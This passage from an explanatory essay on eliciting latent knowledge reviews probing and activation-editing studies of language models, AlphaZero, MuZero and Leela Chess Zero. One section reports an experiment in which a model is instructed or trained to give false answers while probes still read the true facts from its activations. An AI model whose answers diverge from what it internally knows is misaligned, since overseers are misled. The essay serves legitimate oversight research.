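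A probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has one feature for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on. A probe could multiply each feature by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results, which would put every city near the middle of its country. The model would represent only which country a city is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels.

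To test for this, the researchers left whole countries out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to predict the locations of places in them. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. For New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing. For dates, leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

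The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They concede that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result. As in Othello, the probe also needs to outperform a baseline, because counts of which words occur together already give a rough map. However, earlier studies using such counts covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

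The researchers also found single neurons that respond to location or date, and changed their activations in the smallest model. They gave this model prompts ending in "was written in 19" about a famous song, film and book, and held one "time neuron" at a series of fixed values. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for all three works.

In another test, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten words whose predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, "Europe" appeared several times in the list. When it followed a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the region's tallest active volcanoes, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, roughly a sevenfold drop in the word's probability. The lists for the time neurons are harder to interpret. They consist mostly of song and album titles, perhaps partly because the researchers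 had chosen articles about places and recent entertainment. Because all the lists include only the worst cases, they don't show how much the model relies on these neurons in general.

Gurnee and Tegmark write that such representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". Paris has the same coordinates whatever happens in a text, so a map of such facts is neither a state estimate nor a transition model. In the vault example, it would correspond to the floor plan, which is useful for working out where a thief could go but doesn't show whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The researchers conjecture that a fuller causal model uses these maps, but say they haven't shown this.

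### Attempts to move a city or a cup

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether editing a model's map changes its answers. They gave one of their models, the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo, prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and edited the activations for the city's name halfway through the network. As in the original Othello experiment, they used the gradient of a probe to make the edits, but this probe predicted latitude and longitude.

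Eighty steps towards the city's true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps in the opposite direction cut it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near the limit of its ability, so better coordinates could not help much, whereas removing them did great harm. But steps that increase a probe's error can push activations far outside their normal range. The collapse in accuracy could be due to general damage, in which case it would be little evidence about whether the model uses the map.

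Moving a city to a specific wrong place is a better test. The researchers gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires and passed the edited activations to a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. As expected, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the changes were too small to change the classifier's answer. The Othello edits, by contrast, made the network predict almost exactly the legal moves on the edited board.

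A model's representation of positions given only in the prompt is closer to a state estimate. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the relation between the objects almost perfectly. The researchers also tested whether adding the directions for "above" and "right" gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The sum matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 after they reduced the activations to a few main dimensions, but only 0.40 in the full activations, so this additive pattern describes a small part of what the model represents at that point.

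They then added the direction for a relation to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. In 100 attempts per relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that wouldn't explain why "behind" failed. A simpler explanation for the successes is that the edit may only have made a word such as "above" more likely, since the correct answer was the name of the direction. Asking a question whose answer depends on the object's new position, such as what would happen if it fell, would test whether the edit changed more than the choice of word. The experiments cover only static scenes.

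### Who lives where

To understand a description of several people, a model must track which facts belong to whom. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that linear probes could read the properties of objects in a story from the activations of the language models BART and T5, and that editing the activations changed the generated text in predictable ways. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed a method that outputs whole statements, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

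Each text describes two people by name, country, favourite food and occupation. Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, so the method detects the parts of a statement and then identifies which belong together.

The researchers start with one probe for each category. For every value in a category, such as "Peru", they average the activations of tokens that express it and subtract the category's overall average, which gives a direction uᵢ. To classify a token with activations Z, the probe finds the value with the largest product uᵢ · Z. If that product is below a threshold, the probe classifies the token as expressing nothing in the category.

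Given "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy.", these probes find two names and two countries but not who lives where. To match people to countries, the method relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, which found that a token's activations contain a component for its meaning and a binding component. The binding component of "Greg" is similar to that of "Peru" but not to that of "Italy".

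To find the part of the activations that holds this component, the researchers moved the binding components of the two people to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer tell who lived where. They then considered small changes x to the activations of the names and y to those of the countries. Let F(x, y) be the average probability that the model gives the right country. Neither change helps much alone, but if x and y mark the same person in a matching way, F rises. The matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to x and y records which pairs of directions have this joint effect. Factoring it as USVᵀ and keeping the 50 strongest directions gives a measure of how strongly two tokens are bound:

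d(Zₛ, Zₜ) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

For each country, food or occupation in the text, the method picks the name with the highest d and outputs the pair as a statement. In the example, d is higher between "Peru" and "Greg" than between "Peru" and "Laura", so the output is LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

When the researchers swapped the 50-dimensional component between two people in a text about three people, the model's answers swapped too, which supports this account. But the measure d didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues say the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

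### Right inside, wrong in the answer

The researchers built the category probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the decoded statements with the answers the model gave when they asked it about each person. Then they made the model answer wrongly, in one case by putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text and in another by training it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The scores below are the number of correct statements that a method found, divided by the number of distinct statements in its output and the correct set combined:

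| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish story, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probes. The model trained to lie about Spanish texts never gave a correct answer, yet the probes could still read most of the correct statements from its activations. An overseer would need to treat these statements as leads to check, because the probes recovered all six facts in only 9% of those texts, compared with 26% before the training.

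A third case involved gender stereotypes. The text specified the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations, and the researchers asked the model about one of them. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the drop was much smaller for the probes. The bias therefore seems to act partly on the binding and partly on how the model uses it to answer. Reading the activations avoids only the second effect, because an accurate report of a biased representation is still biased.

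These are some of the most direct results for ELK, since the activations held the right answer while the output was wrong. The researchers found the binding directions using only names and countries, and the same directions worked for foods and occupations, which is a small step towards answering questions that nobody labelled. But every fact was written in the text. A person who read it would believe exactly what the probes decode, so the test can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

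### When the situation changes

The people in those texts never move house or change jobs, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which things change. Each text describes seven numbered boxes containing various objects, then describes objects being put into boxes, removed or moved between boxes. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the right objects.

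If the model kept an up-to-date picture of the situation, its activations at the last word should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on those activations in CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised in programming. For objects mentioned in the text, probes that predicted which box an object was in, regardless of which box was being queried, were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

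The model apparently gathers the relevant facts once the question identifies the box. Probes for the box's earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, so the model did not work through the changes in order from one layer to the next. An Othello network also reconstructs its board from the list of moves each time, but it reconstructs the whole board.

When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a tag to the object that suppresses its name as an answer, whichever box the question is about. A model that updated the contents of each box would not need such a tag. The researchers predicted several kinds of mistakes from this mechanism and found them in the model's answers. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the mistakes.

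These results differ from those for BART and T5, which do seem to represent how a situation evolves. The difference may be that the encoders in BART and T5 process text in both directions. The activations for an object's first mention can therefore reflect a later sentence that moves it, which is impossible in a left-to-right model like CodeLlama. A reporter for such a model might have to collect information from the whole text, or pose a question before the answer exists anywhere in the activations. That would still be a way to query the model, but the vault's predictor was supposed to have inferred the situation before any question was posed.

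### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from a theory of what a good predictor needs to represent. They generated training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens must track the probability of each hidden state to predict the tokens as well as possible. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state.

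Let η be a row of these probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving to state j, starting from state i. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. This is Bayes' rule combined with a step of the transition model.

One illustration is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three hidden states, named after what they emit. S₀ always emits 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ always emits 1 and moves to Sᵣ, and Sᵣ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀. Before seeing any output, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3.

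Suppose the first token is 1. It can't have come from S₀. It could have come from S₁, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case the process is now in Sᵣ. Or it could have come from Sᵣ, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the process is now in S₀. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives a belief of 2/3 for Sᵣ and 1/3 for S₀. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 1 |
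| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference and make mistakes one step later. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors networks that represent more than that prediction.

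Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two more complicated processes. One, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the final layer's activations to the true beliefs reproduced the fractal. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the linear map could not have created it by itself.

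The other process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The network represented them well only across all its layers combined. The distances between beliefs in the activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions that didn't yet affect its next-token prediction, and a reporter that read only the last layer would have missed them.

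A belief state is an estimate that gives each possible hidden state a probability. The researchers showed that the network represents these estimates, but they didn't look for the computation that updates them or test the effect of editing them. Their processes had three to five hidden states and at most three distinct tokens. For natural language, they expect the belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

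### The same geometry in larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues extended the result to six current open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 with up to 9 billion weights. Without training the models further, they gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model. They repeated this for 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the models' training data. They chose processes that the models could learn to predict well.

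Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on activations from the last 5,000 letters recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers edited the part of the activations that the probes read, targeted edits left the predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models had to work out the process from the prompt alone, and they seem to use the resulting belief states to make predictions.

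The largest model's final predictions for a typical process were about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters. Readouts that Balcells and colleagues trained on intermediate layers usually came closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output did. However, they trained the readouts on those true probabilities, which nobody would have for a question that people can't check.

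*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in the original experiments determines the entire toy language, so a network's success there doesn't show that it would do the same with real language. Nobody has a list of the hidden states in real text, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them without labels in Gemma-2-9B. He grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and kept 13 groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. He then tested whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did.

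Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three random groups did. Only one of the five also had a positive result when Levinson steered the model towards a corner of the shape. This group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and even if they hold up, grammatical person is very different from a hidden fact about the world.

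Editing beliefs may also require more care than editing the representation of an Othello board. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model's estimates of a distribution's mean and spread lie on curved surfaces in its activations. Adding a fixed direction can move the activations off the surface and change things the researcher meant to keep constant, while edits that follow the curve do this less.

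### Rhymes planned in advance

A belief state contains information about many future tokens, and Shai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that single activations in ordinary language models do too. Poetry is a clear example, because a writer who wants a line to rhyme has to consider its last word early on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming poetry. They approximated the model's computation with interpretable features and traced how these features affect one another.

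Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though this didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a word like this made the line end with it 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

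The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, so this counts as look-ahead. But "rabbit" is a word the model will write itself. If the model were reading someone else's poem, the same feature could be a forecast of what the poet wrote. Finding "rabbit" with a probe at the line break doesn't by itself show whether the feature is a prediction about the world or part of the model's policy.

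## Concepts and look-ahead inside AlphaZero and its relatives

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and it became stronger than any human player at all three. Its design is closer to the SmartVault's than a language model's is, because one part works out the results of actions and another part judges them. The judging part is a neural network f. For a position s, it outputs

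(p, v) = f(s)

where p gives a probability for each legal move and v estimates the result of the game. The other part is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. From each position it reaches, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, N(s, a) is how many times it has tried that move, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c sets the weight of the network's first guess. The search starts with moves to which the network gives high probability and gradually shifts to those that turn out well. Training then adjusts p to match how often the search tried each move, and v to match how the game ended.

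AlphaZero's search computes the position that follows a move by applying the rules of chess, which programmers supplied. These rules are its transition model, so the model is exact even for moves that AlphaZero would never play. The network receives the whole board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position as Othello-GPT does. It has learned to judge positions, for instance whether an attack will succeed. If AlphaZero has latent knowledge, it lies in these judgements, which the network expresses only as move probabilities and a single number.

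### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has no rulebook for its search to apply, so it learns a transition model. It consists of three functions:

z₀ = h(s)

(zₖ₊₁, r̂ₖ) = g(zₖ, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ)

MuZero's function h encodes the current state as a list of numbers z₀. The function g takes such a list and an action and returns the next list and a predicted reward r̂, while f takes a list and returns move probabilities and a value. The search runs entirely on these lists. An engineer can run g on its own with any action, so MuZero seems to have the predictor that the vault example requires.

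However, MuZero's training doesn't require z to describe the environment. Training applies g for a few steps to the actions from a stretch of real play, then compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with those produced by play and search. It never compares z with what the agent went on to observe. In the theory behind this approach, a model is "value equivalent" if it gives the right values for a set of policies, whatever else it leaves out.

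He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's models meet even this standard. They trained agents on three games with no randomness: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of n actions, they measured the gap between the rewards the environment gave and the rewards the model predicted,

| Σ γᵏ (rₖ − r̂ₖ) |, summed from k = 0 to n − 1

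where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. When the agent followed its own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with every added step. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error was. Models saved early in training were also poor at predicting the rewards of the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

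These errors limited what the agents could gain by planning. To isolate the transition model, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. They then also stopped using p to guide the search, so it could explore any action. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. When they restored p, planning did somewhat better than the network's choices without search in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They conclude that p saves time and also keeps the search to actions for which the model is accurate.

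MuZero's transition model is separable from the policy, but it was trained on data generated by the policy's actions. Its predictions are therefore worst for actions the policy would reject, where an overseer would need them most. The same could happen to the vault's predictor if it learned only from one cautious operator's actions. These experiments measured errors in predicted reward in three simple games, so they don't show how accurate MuZero's model is in chess or Go.

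### Human chess concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero's network was trained without human games, so any human concepts inside it must have formed through self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested for a large set of them, defining a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. Some came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, including material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen.

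For each concept, they trained a linear probe on positions from human games. As with Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, training penalized large weights, but this penalty grows with the weights' absolute size instead of their squares. This pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a function converted the probe's weighted sum into a probability. They repeated this for all 20 layers of the network's main body and for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. Probes on the raw input and on the untrained network served as baselines.

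For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. In the trained network, accuracy typically increased over about the first ten layers and then levelled off. A longer preprint with the same title, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), reports that after 64,000 steps the r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards.

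Probe accuracy for threats, material and imbalance (a score for the mix of pieces each side has) peaked in the early layers and then fell. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Other concepts, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop, were hard to predict at any depth. Most of the concepts with low accuracy involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights is partly responsible, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and the probe would need more activations to cover them. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network lacks these concepts.

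One successful probe was trained to predict Stockfish's total score, but its largest errors seem to reflect information that AlphaZero's network represents and Stockfish's score leaves out. In 12 of the positions where the probe was furthest from the real score, its score was more favourable to White. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore an unfinished exchange because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network needs to take the next capture into account.

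Another probe detected whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose throughout the network. This suggests at least one move of look-ahead inside the network, before any search. But all these results are correlations. McGrath and colleagues did not edit the concepts to see whether AlphaZero's moves changed, and they concede that a probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Their concepts also seem to describe mainly the earlier layers. They could not explain most of the components they found when they decomposed the later layers' activations without using labels.

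### Teaching grandmasters concepts that have no name

A list of human concepts will miss anything a network has learned that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for such knowledge, using its own choices as labels. They went through AlphaZero's games and collected positions where two versions of the network, about 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move. For each position, they ran the search and compared the line it chose with inferior lines it had also explored.

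They assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the network represents it as a direction v in a layer's activations. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ those at the same step of an inferior one. The method looks for the vector that solves

minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

so the concept must be at least as strong all along the preferred line. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. (As written, v = 0 also satisfies the constraints, so a working version needs some margin to exclude it.) To check the method, the researchers applied a version of it to concepts with known labels. At the layer they used most, the constraints held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

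Two filters removed most of the vectors. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that met its constraints, then chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to match the final version's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the student learned much more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

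The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct its vector more accurately from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The test is a rather indirect measure of novelty, because a direction can be less common in human games without being unknown to strong players.

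Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), lists how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

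| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 of 16.) Together, the four grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The student network was compared with one that learned from random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group, so it's hard to say how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

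One concept led to an early bishop move that provokes a pawn advance and later makes a queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural". The researchers could describe the concept only roughly, and they mapped its connections to familiar concepts such as control of space.

For ELK, it is encouraging that the researchers found useful knowledge without knowing in advance what to look for, and taught it to grandmasters without having a word for it. But the grandmasters learned to choose what AlphaZero would choose, and the study scored their answers against AlphaZero's. In chess, anyone who doubts a move can play it out or check it with another engine. If the same method taught people to prefer the plans of an AI system running the vault, they would not learn from it whether those plans kept the diamond safe. A concept vector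 explains a preference between two lines of play, so it isn't an answer to a question about the world.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

AlphaZero looks ahead by searching, but its network might also do so internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same basic design (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They switched off the search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass through the network. Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine activations one square at a time.

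Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a much smaller network does not, because solving these probably takes more than rules of thumb. They count each player's turn as a separate move. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6 (first move), Black captures it (second), and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate (third).

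Their first experiment used activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. A large fall in the log odds of the winning move means that the square held information the network needed. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to the move.

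As expected, the changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the late layers. But in the middle layers, the destination of the third move became important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

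A square can be important in a tactic for many reasons, so its importance alone doesn't prove look-ahead. The researchers also found an attention head, L12H12, that often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

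Other heads follow the way pieces move, and the team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move but should have struggled to work out its consequences. In puzzles with a longer best line, this edit cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

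Finally, they trained a probe to predict the destination of the third move. For every square y, it computes a score from the activations h of that square and of the first move's destination t₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

where U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The highest score gives the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

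Together, these results are good evidence that Leela's network uses look-ahead in some positions. However, the puzzles are especially suited to look-ahead because the opponent's reply is usually obvious and the winning line is forced. In 83% of them, the first two moves go to the same square, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 combined.

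Using patching, Jenner and colleagues also found no special importance for the opponent's reply, the one move in the line that Leela doesn't choose. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look worse. Like the planned rhymes in Claude, these results are better evidence that the model plans its own actions than that it predicts the rest of the world.

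### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move's destination was weak but better than one on a random network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, but patching again showed no clear direct effect.

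The mechanism varies greatly with the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to, and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, matters more in long lines without checkmate. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head seems to matter much. A reporter that found future moves by following L12H12 would work in some puzzles and fail in others.

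Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other line, and disrupting only the third move often had the same effect. This suggests that later moves in both lines affect the choice. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has learned separate patterns for many kinds of tactic may produce the same effects without any general procedure for working out what follows from a move.

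### Winning moves that the output drops

The Leela experiments above mostly used puzzles that the network solves, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked at failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They adapted the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped after a given layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of Leela that outputs move probabilities. In a tournament between the resulting players, Elo ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,670 with all but the last layer and 2,268 with the full network.

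In some puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move the highest probability but the final output ranked another move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They used filters like those in the earlier study, also required the network to find the rest of the winning line after being given the first move, and found 8,648. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

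With so many layers, one may land on the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The destination square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, as did the single weight in L12H12. In puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer, removing that weight displaced it from first place 29.9% of the time. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. So the look-ahead is present in many of these positions, though perhaps not in all.

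To find out what overrides it, they measured which kinds of move each layer favours. Suppose a layer gives move m a probability π(m), and the move changes a Stockfish score c, such as king safety, from c(s) to c(sₘ). The layer's preference for that concept is the average change:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Favouring safer moves probably makes sense in ordinary games but is wrong in positions where a sacrifice wins.

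The researchers tested this by using positions from ordinary play to calculate the direction in the activations that most changes a preference, then pushing the activations along it. The best setting, chosen on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats near the end of its computation. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

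Steering in random directions had far less effect, which supports the idea that caution suppresses the winning move. But with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so steering doesn't only recover solutions that a layer had already found. It also makes the network bolder in general, which tends to help on puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues haven't traced the exact mechanism that overrides the winning move, and they tested these interventions on only one network.

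The network probably makes this mistake because such positions are too rare in training for it to have learned the exception. The training objective doesn't explain the mistake, since the search that supplies Leela's training targets gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits when the researchers ran it.

### What the network computes and what it plays

In forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead finds the winning line, but the network plays a quiet move instead. An observer who saw only that move would wrongly conclude that the network had missed the win. Damaging the look-ahead makes the winning move less likely, so the network does use it. But the look-ahead doesn't determine the move, and a researcher who had found the circuit would wrongly predict that the network would play the win. Feng and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal representation and output in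 a language model, but they had deliberately induced its false answers, whereas Leela's mistakes arose from ordinary training.

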